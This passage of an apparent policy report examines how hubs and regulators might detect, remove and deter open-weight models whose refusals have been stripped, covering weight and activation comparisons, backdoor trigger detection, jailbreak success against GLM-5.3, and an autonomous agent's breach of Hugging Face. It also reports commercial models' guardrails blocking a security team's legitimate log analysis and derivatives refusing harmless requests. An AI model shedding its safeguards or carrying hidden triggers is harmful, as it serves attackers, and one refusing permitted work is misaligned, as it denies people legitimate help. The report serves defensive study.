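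For Qwen 2.5, 26 of the summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. Qwen did use emoji more often, in half of its replies to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. Some summaries described refusals, so a hub could use the method to check whether fine-tuning had affected a model's refusals. But no summary mentioned political text, which made up about 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, so finding no sign of a subject doesn't show that the training left it out.

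A million conversations per upload is also far too many for routine scanning. Subtracting the weights is cheap, but interpreting the result isn't.

If the parent model is missing, the same analysis can use the upload's own weights instead. Zhong and Raghunathan found that this worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others, so a hub couldn't rely on it.

If a modified model has been compressed, subtracting the base model's weights leaves rounding errors as well as the fine-tuning changes. Suppose a repackager rounds each weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix to the nearest multiple of 0.01. The typical error is about 0.003 per weight. If the errors behave like random noise, the largest singular value of the error matrix is about 2 × 0.003 × √4,096, or nearly 0.4. A fine-tuning change much smaller than that would be hidden by the errors, but a larger one would still stand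 out. If the uncompressed version is on the same hub, it makes more sense to examine that one and then confirm that the compressed copy came from it.

### Comparing activations

The next step is to compare the two models' internal activations. The comparison in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* takes very little compute because it runs each model on only about 50,000 tokens of web text. The AI agent that interpreted the results could also ask the two models five questions.

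The agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but couldn't see the activations did so for 39%. The first agent got most of the details right for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

The method doesn't always need the exact parent. For ten of the test models, the researchers replaced the parent with an earlier version that hadn't had any chat training. The difference then included all the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning, but the agent did about as well as before. This is useful to a hub that can identify a model's family but not its immediate parent.

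However, broad chat-style training left little or no trace, so a general-purpose model with its refusals removed could easily escape this test.

Tests aimed at refusals, such as Hurtado's and Messenger's, fill some of this gap, but changes in refusal activations are an unreliable guide to behaviour. Han and Takahashi measured the cosine of the angle between each fine-tune's refusal direction and its parent's, which is 1 when the direction hasn't changed. Among fine-tunes of one small Llama model, the cosine ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. Across the models they examined, the cosine was only weakly related to how much worse the fine-tunes did on tests of safety and ability. One coding model kept almost the same refusal direction as its Qwen parent but scored 13 points lower on safety.

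### Testing behaviour

The most direct check is to ask the model harmful questions and see whether it answers. Lin and colleagues tested 106 models this way, using five prompts from each of 11 categories of harm. They counted a reply as compliant if it contained none of 227 common refusal phrases. On average, the uncensored models complied with 69% of the prompts and the censored ones with 23%. Because this method also counts gibberish as compliance, they had two language models rate on a scale from 1 to 5 how harmful the replies were. The uncensored models averaged above 4 and the censored ones below 2.

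The table compares uncensored models with their parents, for 12 models made by each method.

| How the model was made | Compliance of the modified model | Compliance of its parents |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 77.6% | 20.6% |
| Direct edits that remove refusals | 68.0% | 12.5% |
| Merging | 65.8% | 62.5% |
| Compression | 68.1% | 71.9% |

Merged and compressed models mostly behaved like the models they were made from. Of the 11,598 uncensored models, 8,647 were compressed copies. If a hub can match each copy to its source, it could test the source once and apply the result to all the copies, leaving about 3,000 models to test.

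Sokhansanj tested 20 models with modified safeguards and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 74.1% of unsafe prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 18.8%. But the two groups' compliance rates overlap. The most cautious modified model complied with 35% of the prompts, while an official DeepSeek release complied with 41%.

A threshold of 45% would have caught 19 of the 20 modified models and flagged none of the five unmodified ones, but five models are too few to establish a false positive rate. A test that wrongly flagged 45% of all harmless models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none out of five.

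Comparing each model with its parent makes the results easier to interpret. One Qwen model complied with 4% of the prompts and its modified version with 67%, so somebody had clearly changed it. The DeepSeek model's rise from 41% to 59% is weaker evidence of a change, because with the 55 prompts that Lin and colleagues used, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

The choice of prompts also affects which models a test catches. Lin and colleagues' uncensored models complied with 89% of requests about malware but only 40% of requests for adult content, so a test made up mostly of adult content requests would have missed some of these models.

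Lin and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every model, since installing one takes at least ten minutes. At that rate, one machine would need 55 years to install 2.9 million models, but a hub with 100 machines could finish in about 200 days and would then have only new uploads to test. Hugging Face grew by roughly 3,000 models a day between September 2025 and July 2026, and installing those would occupy about 21 machines. Questioning the models takes additional time, and the largest ones need far more expensive hardware, so the cost could be several times higher. A large hub could probably still afford this, though a university group could not.

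### Models with hidden triggers

Behavioural tests usually miss a backdoor because standard prompts don't contain its secret trigger. Comparing the modified model's weights with the original's can help, since the change that created the backdoor is in the file even when nothing triggers it. This approach suits adapters particularly well because an adapter is already the difference between two models. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* looks for backdoors directly in adapter files.

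Zhong and Raghunathan's method can detect a trigger only when someone uses it. For each direction from the weight comparison, the method records the highest and lowest match with the model's activations so far, and it flags any text whose match falls outside that range.

If the first n texts are all ordinary and arrive in random order, the newest has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. Either would be a false alarm, so with t directions the chance of one is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, guaranteeing a rate of no more than 1% takes 256,000 texts. The real rate should fall faster, because many directions move together and one text often breaks several records at once.

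The method usually caught triggers the first time they appeared. Zhong and Raghunathan's headline figures are 93% to 100%, but in one of their nine set-ups the method flagged only 67% of the replies to prompts with the trigger. They attribute this to an overlap between that trigger and the ordinary conversations used to set the normal range, and report a much better result with a different trigger.

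A hub that only stores files has no conversations to monitor. It could generate some, but as Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge, this kind of audit can't reveal a backdoor unless the trigger appears in the text. The method is therefore more useful to a company that runs the model for customers. Reading the weights alone would suit a hub better, but Astra's attempts to do so were unreliable even on very small models.

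### Scanning 2.9 million models

Suppose a hub applies a single test to all 2.9 million models, and about 12,200 of them are stripped, the number 10a Labs counted. If the test catches 90% of the stripped models and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it would flag 10,980 stripped models and 28,878 harmless ones. Nearly three in four flags would be wrong, because there are 237 other models for every stripped one. Reviewing each flag for half an hour would keep 11 people busy for a year.

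Now suppose the hub searches names and descriptions first. The search produces a shortlist of 17,000 models, about the size of Lin and colleagues' collection, and 9,000 of the 12,200 stripped models are on it. The table shows what the same test would find on the shortlist and in the rest of the hub.

| Models tested | Number tested | Stripped models caught | Harmless models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
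|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hub | 2,900,000 | 10,980 | 28,878 | 28% |
| Shortlist | 17,000 | 8,100 | 80 | 99% |
| Everything not on the shortlist | 2,883,000 | 2,880 | 28,798 | 9% |

Checking names first removes almost all the false alarms and still finds about three-quarters of the stripped models that a full scan would catch. But it misses 4,100 stripped models, including all 3,200 whose names and descriptions gave no sign of the stripping. Some people who upload stripped models without saying so may have more to hide than those who advertise it.

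The hub could look for the rest by adding another test. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, running it on everything flagged in the full scan would leave 9,882 correct flags and only 289 wrong ones. At ten minutes per model, 20 machines could load all the flagged models in about two weeks. In practice the mistakes would be related to some extent, since both tests may wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless model.

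The 1% false positive rate is also optimistic. Hurtado measured 11% on unfamiliar model families. At that rate, scanning the whole hub would produce about 318,000 false alarms, while scanning the shortlist would produce 880, which a small team could handle.

A hub can also use download counts to decide what to scan first. Models from twenty accounts made up 85.8% of the downloads that Sokhansanj could track, so a hub that starts with the most popular uploads can cover most downloads long before it has scanned everything. Download counts are only a rough guide to how many people use a model, though, because one person may download the same model many times, and a single copy can serve thousands of people through a website.

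### Organisations choosing someone else's model

Scanning is most valuable to an organisation that is about to adopt someone else's model. If a hospital finds that a fine-tuned model has lost its safeguards, it can protect its patients by choosing another, though the unsafe model remains available to everyone else.

An organisation in this position can also tolerate many more false alarms. If it picks at random from ten similar fine-tunes, one of which is unsafe, the risk of choosing the unsafe one is 10%. If it first applies a test that catches 90% of unsafe models and wrongly rejects 11% of safe ones, the risk falls to about 1.2%. It will probably reject one of the nine safe models, but cutting the false positive rate to 1% would hardly change the risk.

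The organisation can also reject any upload unless it knows the model's parent and training history, so a missing parent is a reason to choose another model rather than a technical obstacle. A hub could impose the same rule only by turning away many harmless uploads.

With only a few candidates, the organisation can test each one thoroughly. Han and Takahashi describe a procedure for deciding whether to release, block or patch a public fine-tune. It uses 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, covering harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability. Testing every model on Hugging Face this way would take about 36 billion prompts.

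Han and Takahashi compared 12 derivatives of two small models, most of them fine-tunes, with the original chat models. Their results show why a label can't replace testing. One derivative of the Llama model, labelled as having its refusals removed, lost only 1.9 points out of 100 on safety, while another lost 14.2. On average, the Qwen derivatives were slightly safer than their parent, but they refused far more harmless requests, losing 20 points on that measure. A hospital might reject such a model too, because patients need answers to awkward questions. The sample is small and was chosen partly for variety, so it doesn't show how common these problems are.

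Han and Takahashi also offer a patch as an alternative to rejecting a damaged model. It is a small adapter that strengthens refusals, takes a minute or two to prepare for each model family, and then works on any fine-tune from that family. On the Llama derivatives, which had lost 4.9 points of safety on average, the patch added 8.5 points. It also raised safety on the Qwen derivatives, but some versions caused more needless refusals or reduced general ability. They tested the patch with fixed sets of prompts and don't claim that it would withstand people who adapt their requests to get around it. An organisation that uses the patch would still have to repeat its own tests before letting anyone use the model.

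## Removing flagged models and refusing to run them

An organisation that finds a damaged fine-tune can choose another model. A hub must decide whether to keep distributing it, and a company that runs models for customers must decide whether to offer it.

### What Hugging Face can do with a flagged model

Hugging Face's content policy, as quoted in *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, a page from the terms-archiving service ConductAtlas, lists the steps staff may take after someone reports a model. They can take the model out of the site's rankings, tag it as not for all audiences, restrict how other users interact with it, or ask the uploader to change it. They can also remove it, or suspend or close the uploader's account. The policy sets no threshold for suspension and no deadline for answering an uploader's complaint.

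The milder steps work best when the uploader can fix the problem. In *Illegal or restricted content*, no-mad, a Hugging Face staff member, told the owners of a hosted tool that the company had flagged it over material in its gallery. No-mad said they could still edit the tool, and that Hugging Face would reinstate it once they removed the material or added guardrails. This approach makes little sense for a model stripped of its refusals, because the lack of refusals is usually why the uploader published it.

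Hugging Face's content policy bans content designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to a sentence quoted by ConductAtlas. Another ConductAtlas page notes that the company also reserves the right to moderate material outside the listed categories, case by case. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a similar approach of analysing the tensions in each context. The policy dates from April 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* had recorded no change to it by 21 October 2026.

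Hugging Face's rules give it ample power to take down a model whose safeguards have been removed, but they don't specify whether the lack of safeguards is enough to justify doing so.

### One removal in October

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. In November, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the same account still offered another GLM-5.3 derivative with its refusals removed. Anyone could download it after accepting some conditions. The uploader claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

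A second account offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. This model seems to fit the policy's ban at least as well as the one Hugging Face removed. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Its procedure starts with a report, so perhaps somebody had reported only the model it removed.

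Most stripped models are harder to judge. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, and few of the labels included a purpose. The developer of a popular removal tool told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals just turns a model into "an answering machine". On that view, a stripped model is no more designed for attacks than a search engine is.

The code-sharing site GitHub has a clearer rule for a similar problem. It allows code that is useful to both attackers and researchers, assumes that people post it with good intentions, and may restrict specific code in rare cases of very widespread abuse. For AI tools that could produce prohibited material, such as nonconsensual sexual images, GitHub also considers how the makers configured and marketed them.

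Moderators can easily check how a model is marketed, but an uploader can just as easily delete the word "offensive" from its name without changing the weights. Removing the word still makes the model harder to find, so a rule against such marketing could keep it from some casual users even if the file stays up.

### How much GLM-5.3 can do

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and published the results in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model can build complete cyber exploits on its own, much like Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because of this ability.

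*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. The benchmark uses known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3's rate of 12% is far below the 54.4% that Z.ai reported on the same benchmark. The two figures probably measure different things, because ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress towards an exploit.

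Anthropic's second benchmark tests whether a model can take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. With only 100 tasks, the gap could easily be due to chance. But GLM-5.2, released in June, had solved none of them, so the improvement was quick.

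The work can also be cheap. Kumari describes a test in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Known flaws are easier to exploit than undiscovered ones, but they still work against the many people who install updates late.

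Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with open models, and Tom's Hardware suggests commercial interest may partly explain its concern. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar view of the model's abilities, ranking GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model in a 17 September assessment that Fasano and colleagues quote.

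A hub that removes only stripped copies may not stop an attacker who presents the work as ordinary security research, because the official version is on the same hub and may not refuse. In CAISI's earlier *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the official model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step. Z.ai's hardening of GLM-5.3 may have changed this. Removing stripped copies should make more difference for subjects on which the official model does refuse.

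### Removing an original or a repackager

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly copies multiply. Working for the AI security company 10a Labs, the researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and listed everything published by 15 prolific accounts. They found 17,727 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 classified each one and rejected 30% as irrelevant. That left 3,471 stripped originals, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets.

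Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand. Garcia and colleagues didn't measure how many were wrong or how many stripped models their search missed, and they counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights. The totals are therefore approximate, but the pattern of who makes the models and who copies them is so lopsided that moderate errors wouldn't change it.

At least 1,055 accounts made stripped models, and 61% of them published only one. At least 1,011 accounts repackaged stripped models, but three of these accounts published 52% of the copies (2,905, 936 and 364). Only 24% of the makers also repackaged models, so a hub that acts against makers would miss most repackagers.

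The table compares what different actions would have removed from the 12,182 stripped models that Garcia and colleagues found, leaving out the datasets.

| Action by the hub | Repositories removed | Share of all stripped models |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one average original | 1 | under 0.01% |
| Remove one average original and trace all its copies | 3.4 | 0.03% |
| Remove all originals from one heavily copied maker | 192 | 1.6% |
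| Remove that maker's originals and trace their copies | about 1,990 | 16% |
| Remove all stripped copies from the largest repackager | 2,905 | 24% |
| Remove all stripped copies from the three largest repackagers | 4,205 | 35% |

Removing only the original model accomplishes little because the average original has 2.4 repackaged copies, which are the versions most likely to run on a laptop. Removal accomplishes much more if the hub also traces the copies, which it could do with model descriptions and lineage tests.

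Acting against the largest repackager's account would remove more models in one step, but the originals would stay up and anyone could compress them again. The account runs a semi-automated system and takes requests from the public, who could go to someone else if it disappeared. It is also unclear how many models would lose their last compressed copy, because several repackagers may have converted the same original.

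Closing a repackager's account could also remove many harmless models. The third-largest account has more than 26,000 models, of which GPT-5 classified 364 as stripped. Hugging Face could more sensibly remove those 364 and ask the owner to stop converting such models, as its policy already allows. Agreements with the owners of three accounts might slow the flow of copies considerably, at least until others took over.

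The hub would also have to keep removing models as new ones appeared. According to Garcia and colleagues, stripped originals appeared at a rate of about 89 a month before an automated stripping tool came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. That is about 11 new originals a day and, if the ratio of copies to originals holds, about 26 new copies.

One of the three big repackaging accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection ended. Garcia and colleagues write that its models "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem". Some people had surely downloaded them, and other repackagers may have converted the same originals, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 936 are still publicly downloadable. Counting those would give the best available evidence on whether removing a repackager works.

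Hugging Face also can't remove a copy from another site. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has its own registry of models. Of 1,643 applications on GitHub that used stripped models, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. 30% of the applications ran on one family of stripped models, mainly because Ollama's registry offered it by default. Ollama could therefore affect many applications by removing that family, although their developers could switch to another.

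### The move from Civitai

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Many were useful mainly for making sexual images of women without their consent. The site gave uploaders a short notice period, which its users used to organise an archive.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that people had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. They coordinated on the chat service Discord and shared software that moved models in batches. They hid the models' purpose with generic names such as "Test model", which made searching for a celebrity's name useless. An outside website let people look up a banned model by its old name, old link or hash, and directed them to the new copy.

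The same catalogue made the transfer easy to trace. Researchers at the University of Zurich gave 404 Media a spreadsheet of the deleted models with their hashes, and the reporter searched the archive site with this information to find the new copies. Hashes worked here because the archivists wanted exact copies. Hugging Face could have compared its own files with the same spreadsheet with almost no effort, and could do this automatically if hubs shared the hashes of everything they banned.

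The episode also shows that removal can reduce supply. The 5,000 re-uploads are about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted, and people could find them only if they knew about the archive. The share re-uploaded may be higher, since the reporter could find only what the archive listed, and some models may have gone to other sites.

404 Media got no reply from Hugging Face. The company's policy bans sexual content made without explicit consent but doesn't clearly ban a model that imitates a real person, which someone could also use for satire. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* later identified dozens of models on the site for making pornographic images of famous women. The policy's ambiguity can't excuse these models, whose filenames made their purpose explicit.

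### Laptops and rented processors

Anyone who has a copy of a removed model can still run it if they have the hardware, and small models don't need much. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) quotes the head of an AI security company as saying that a laptop costing about $400 is enough. In Garcia and colleagues' data, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on ordinary laptops and graphics cards.

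Nobody can supervise a model running on a private machine. By contrast, OpenAI will probably notice and ban someone who uses ChatGPT to attack a company, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out.

GLM-5.3 needs much more. Tom's Hardware suggests eight Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy. CAISI, a government body, ran the previous version on cloud servers with H200s and newer chips. Most people who want to run the full model would therefore have to rent processors from a cloud company or pay a service that already runs it.

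Renting is affordable for a serious criminal group. Tom's Hardware cites a price of $3.79 an hour for one H200, so eight cost about $30 an hour. It calculates that generating 100 million tokens would take 11.5 days and cost $8,422, and suggests that such costs may be the biggest obstacle for attackers. But this calculation assumes that the cluster produces only 100 tokens a second. Such a cluster can normally answer many requests at once, so someone running several agents in parallel would pay much less per token.

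A cloud company knows who pays for its processors but doesn't usually monitor what customers do with them. It could ask for proof of identity before renting out enough processors to run a frontier model, such as eight H200s. That would inconvenience relatively few people, because most customers don't need that many. A banned customer could look for a less careful company, perhaps in another country, or use a smaller model such as GLM-5.3-Flash.

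### Selling access to stripped models

A service that runs the model can filter requests and close accounts, as a provider of hosted fine-tuning can. But some services sell what other companies refuse to provide.

SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers stripped versions of open models, including GLM-5.3, through a web page and a programming interface. The company advertises them for offensive cyber operations, testing AI agents and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). One of its founders says defenders need to imitate attackers to keep up with them. The service doesn't yet have robust identity verification, so the company can't know whether a customer is a defender.

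Paid access removes the hardware obstacle and can be very cheap. Garcia and colleagues describe another company that sells mainstream models alongside stripped ones, one of which starts at $0.20 per million input tokens. The company commissioned a stripped model from a well-known maker, and other people then published 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face. Shutting the company down would therefore end its paid service but leave those copies in circulation.

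A company that wants to serve security researchers but not the general public could check customers' identities and employers before giving them access. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software through this programme. If a verified customer misused the model, the company would know whose access to withdraw.

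The company could also screen prompts and replies with a classifier, even when the model's own safeguards have been stripped out. A cybersecurity service could then allow work on exploits but block requests about biological weapons, which its customers don't need. A classifier is less useful for deciding who may work on exploits. An attacker and a defender can ask for the same code, so the company would have to know its customers to make that decision.

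### Image tools on Hugging Face's own servers

Hugging Face also runs models. Its users publish small applications called Spaces, which anyone can try in a browser. Because the company supplies the platform that Spaces run on, it can't argue that it merely stores files.

Bouchaud and Semenzin, of the non-profit AI Forensics, examined up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories in June 2026. They had GLM-5.2 read the source code of those that produced images or video and look for moderation. Only 3% had code that checked the output, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. This review covered only each Space's code, so it wouldn't have detected safeguards inside the models.

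They therefore tested nine leading image-editing models by asking each one to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph. Seven complied with a single plain request. The test doesn't establish that anyone had removed these models' safeguards, and some may never have had any, but the result is the same for a person whose photograph is edited.

Bouchaud and Semenzin also published a handful of their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and always returned an error instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified 73% of the requests as sexual, and the researchers checked a sample of its classifications by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% (about 50) targeted a minor.

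The researchers regard 73% as a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual. But it could also be too high. They deliberately recorded no information about users, so a few persistent people could account for many requests, especially since someone who gets an error is likely to rephrase and try again. People whom commercial services turn away also have fewer other tools than people editing ordinary photographs, so they may be overrepresented. Even if the true share were half as large, running such tools without any filter would be hard to defend.

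A filter would be fairly simple to add. The few Spaces that did check their output mostly used a standard component that detects and withholds explicit images. Hugging Face could require a similar filter for every public Space that edits pictures of people. Users could still download a model and run it themselves, but many presumably chose a Space because they lacked the skill or hardware for that.

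### Whether hubs should remove stripped models

People who favour removal rarely claim that it would stop a determined criminal. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that such a person could strip a model without help, but told Stokel-Walker that free distribution to everyone is "not altogether helpful". Free copies spare people the work of stripping a model themselves, which varies by model. Automated tools can strip a small one in minutes, while Anthropic used 2,200 hours of processor time, worth about $4,400, to strip GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Tom's Hardware. A hub that can't remove everything should start with derivatives of the largest and most capable models, because ready-made copies of those save attackers the most money and effort.

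Some people also seem to want these models for harmful purposes. Garcia and colleagues classified 411 of the 1,643 applications on GitHub as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and for generating malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous. As with the models, nobody checked these labels by hand, and a published application may have few users. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that stripped models had almost no guardrails in a benchmark of requests that terrorists might make. Axios reports that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents, though it doesn't say whether the agents ran on stripped models.

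The case against removal rests largely on security work, where refusals can obstruct defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in an attack that involved tens of thousands of automated actions (Forlini, *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, 2026). *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the company's security team asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attacker's logs, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests. In a statement quoted by The Stack, the team complained that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and used it to go through more than 17,000 log entries.

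*When Guardrails Go Wrong* treats the incident as a clear example of how open models make defence easier. The incident is a good example of why a security team should have a capable model under its own control. But the accounts of the breach describe the team using GLM-5.2 and don't mention a version with its refusals removed. If the official release was enough, the incident supports publishing open weights but provides little evidence about whether a hub should host copies without refusals.

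Stripped models have legitimate uses that an official release can't serve. A company testing its filters needs a model that will produce harmful text for them to catch. Anyone building a detector needs examples to test it on. Lin et al. and Sokhansanj could measure how stripped models behave because the models were public. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

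These uses don't require anonymous downloads, however. A hub could ask people to prove who they are before giving them a stripped version of a highly capable model. It could exempt small models, since anyone can strip those at home. Researchers would lose some time and privacy. A verified user could still pass the file to someone else, and the hub couldn't get it back.

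## Using detection to deter: attribution, licences and law

Identity checks give an investigator a name to start from, though they can't retrieve a file that a verified user has passed on. Without a name, nobody can fine or prosecute the maker of a harmful model, however good the evidence about the model. Deterrence requires someone to find the model, show that it is harmful, connect it with a person and penalise that person. Signatures in the weights and activations help with finding the model and showing what it does, but are little help in identifying who made it.

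### From a file to a person

A lineage test can show that an upload came from a particular Qwen model but not who modified it, since anyone could have downloaded that model. Comparing uploads can reveal slightly more. If models from two accounts differ from the original in almost exactly the same way, one account probably copied the other or the same person runs both, but the weights don't show which.

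Ordinary business records can help identify who is behind a model. A hub records each account's email address, login IP addresses and upload times. A cloud company has records of who paid for its processors, and a service that sells access to a model needs a way to receive payment. An authority can usually get these records through a court if the company is within its jurisdiction. The records may still lead to the wrong person, since the owner of the account that published a model may not have made the model.

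A developer could trace a derivative to a single download by registering everyone who downloads the model and giving each person a copy with slightly different weights. This would work only if the differences survived fine-tuning and compression. Even then, the registered person could have passed the file to someone else. Registration would also end anonymous downloading, which some people value in open models.

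A penalty also requires stronger proof of harm than a hub needs to shortlist a model. Hurtado's test wrongly flagged 14% of harmless models, which is far too many for a criminal case. An authority with a copy of the model can get stronger evidence by asking it and the original the same questions. Intent is harder to prove because people also strip safeguards by accident. The clearest evidence of intent is often the uploader's description, if it advertises that the model never refuses. Uploaders would probably stop writing such descriptions after a few prosecutions, which would make later cases harder to prove.

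### When the penalty outweighs the gain

A person who weighs up the consequences has a reason not to make or share a harmful model if

D · I · P > G

D is the chance that someone finds the model and shows that it is harmful. I is the chance of then identifying the person. P is the average penalty for the people identified, counting anyone who escapes punishment as zero. G is what the person gains. The table applies this condition to three cases, using invented numbers and expressing every penalty and gain in money.

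| Case | D | I | P | Expected penalty | Gain | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who uploads a stripped model under a false name | 90% | 10% | $5,000 | $450 | $500 | No |
| Company that sells access to one | 95% | 90% | $500,000 | $427,500 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Person who makes one and never shares it | 0.1% | 90% | $50,000 | $45 | $500 | No |

Better detectors would make little difference here because the uploader advertises the model, so D is already high. A perfect detector would raise the expected penalty only to $500, while doubling the chance of identification would raise it to $900. The company is the easiest to deter because it needs customers and a bank account. But if it moved to a country where the likely penalty was only $50,000, its expected penalty would fall to $42,750, and it would probably carry on.

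Detection barely affects the person who never shares the model, because no hub or service ever has a copy to test. Police might find the model while investigating something else, but they would then already know whose computer it was on. The penalty alone would deter this person only if it exceeded about $556,000. If the penalty stayed at $50,000, the chance of detection would have to rise about elevenfold, which an authority probably couldn't achieve without searching many private computers.

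Such a person is more likely to get caught by using the model on somebody else. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with making child abuse images with Stable Diffusion, an open image model. Investigators found him because Instagram had reported his account for sending such images to a minor, which a scan of model hubs wouldn't have detected.

False accusations are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence. If F is the chance that an authority wrongly judges a harmless model to be harmful, following the rules reduces a person's expected penalty by only (D − F) · I · P. With the 11% false positive rate that Hurtado measured on unfamiliar model families, the uploader's $450 falls to $395. A careful human review before any penalty should bring F close to zero.

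People who strip safeguards by accident don't meet the condition, because they don't know they are taking a risk. A penalty might encourage them to test a model before uploading it, but a warning from the hub would do the same with less burden.

### What a licence lets a developer enforce

A licence sets the terms on which people may copy and change a model. If those terms restrict the removal of safeguards, as Thinking Machines Lab's do, the developer can ask a hub to take down a derivative that breaches the licence, or sue the person responsible.

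Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify, publish and sell the software "without restriction". Its one condition is that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. A person who removes GLM-5.3's refusals and sells access to the result complies with the licence as long as both stay in place. If the notice is missing, Z.ai can complain, but the seller can put it back. Z.ai could choose a stricter licence for its next model, but people would keep the rights they already have over GLM-5.3.

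Stricter licence terms are also legally uncertain. Copyright normally protects works by human authors, and courts haven't settled whether it covers weights that a computer calculated during training. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract law, which generally binds only people who accepted the terms. Somebody who downloads a repackaged copy from a third party may never have seen them.

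A developer would also have to find and identify the person, and decide that a lawsuit was worth the money. Suing a hobbyist could cost far more than the hobbyist could pay. Asking a hub to remove the file is cheaper and doesn't require knowing who uploaded it, but removal barely penalises the uploader. Restrictive licences are therefore most useful against companies, which have assets to lose and customers who may check that their suppliers have the necessary rights.

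### Two British offences

The UK's Crime and Policing Act contains two new criminal offences aimed at tools that produce sexual images. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect that June, as the law firm DWF explains in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

The more serious offence concerns child sexual abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" them, or to possess or supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, which is broad enough to cover a file of weights, a small adapter or a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says the offence will apply in Scotland as well as in England and Wales. But in late August 2026, the official text of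 the Act still listed the offence as prospective, meaning it was not yet in force.

The images themselves were already illegal. According to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Parliament extended the law on indecent photographs of children to realistic synthetic images in 1994, so it applies whether someone used a camera or an AI model. The new offence would let police act against the maker of a tool without first finding an image made with it.

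It would also apply to a person who keeps such a tool and never shares it. That would raise the penalty but would not help police find the tool. If the private person in the table put the cost of a prison sentence at $500,000, the expected penalty would be $450, still slightly less than the gain.

The other offence, in force since 29 June 2026, concerns fake intimate images of adults. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating such images, punishable by up to three years in prison. Possession alone isn't an offence. Prosecutors don't have to show what the accused privately intended, only that a reasonable person would consider that the accused made or supplied the tool for that use.

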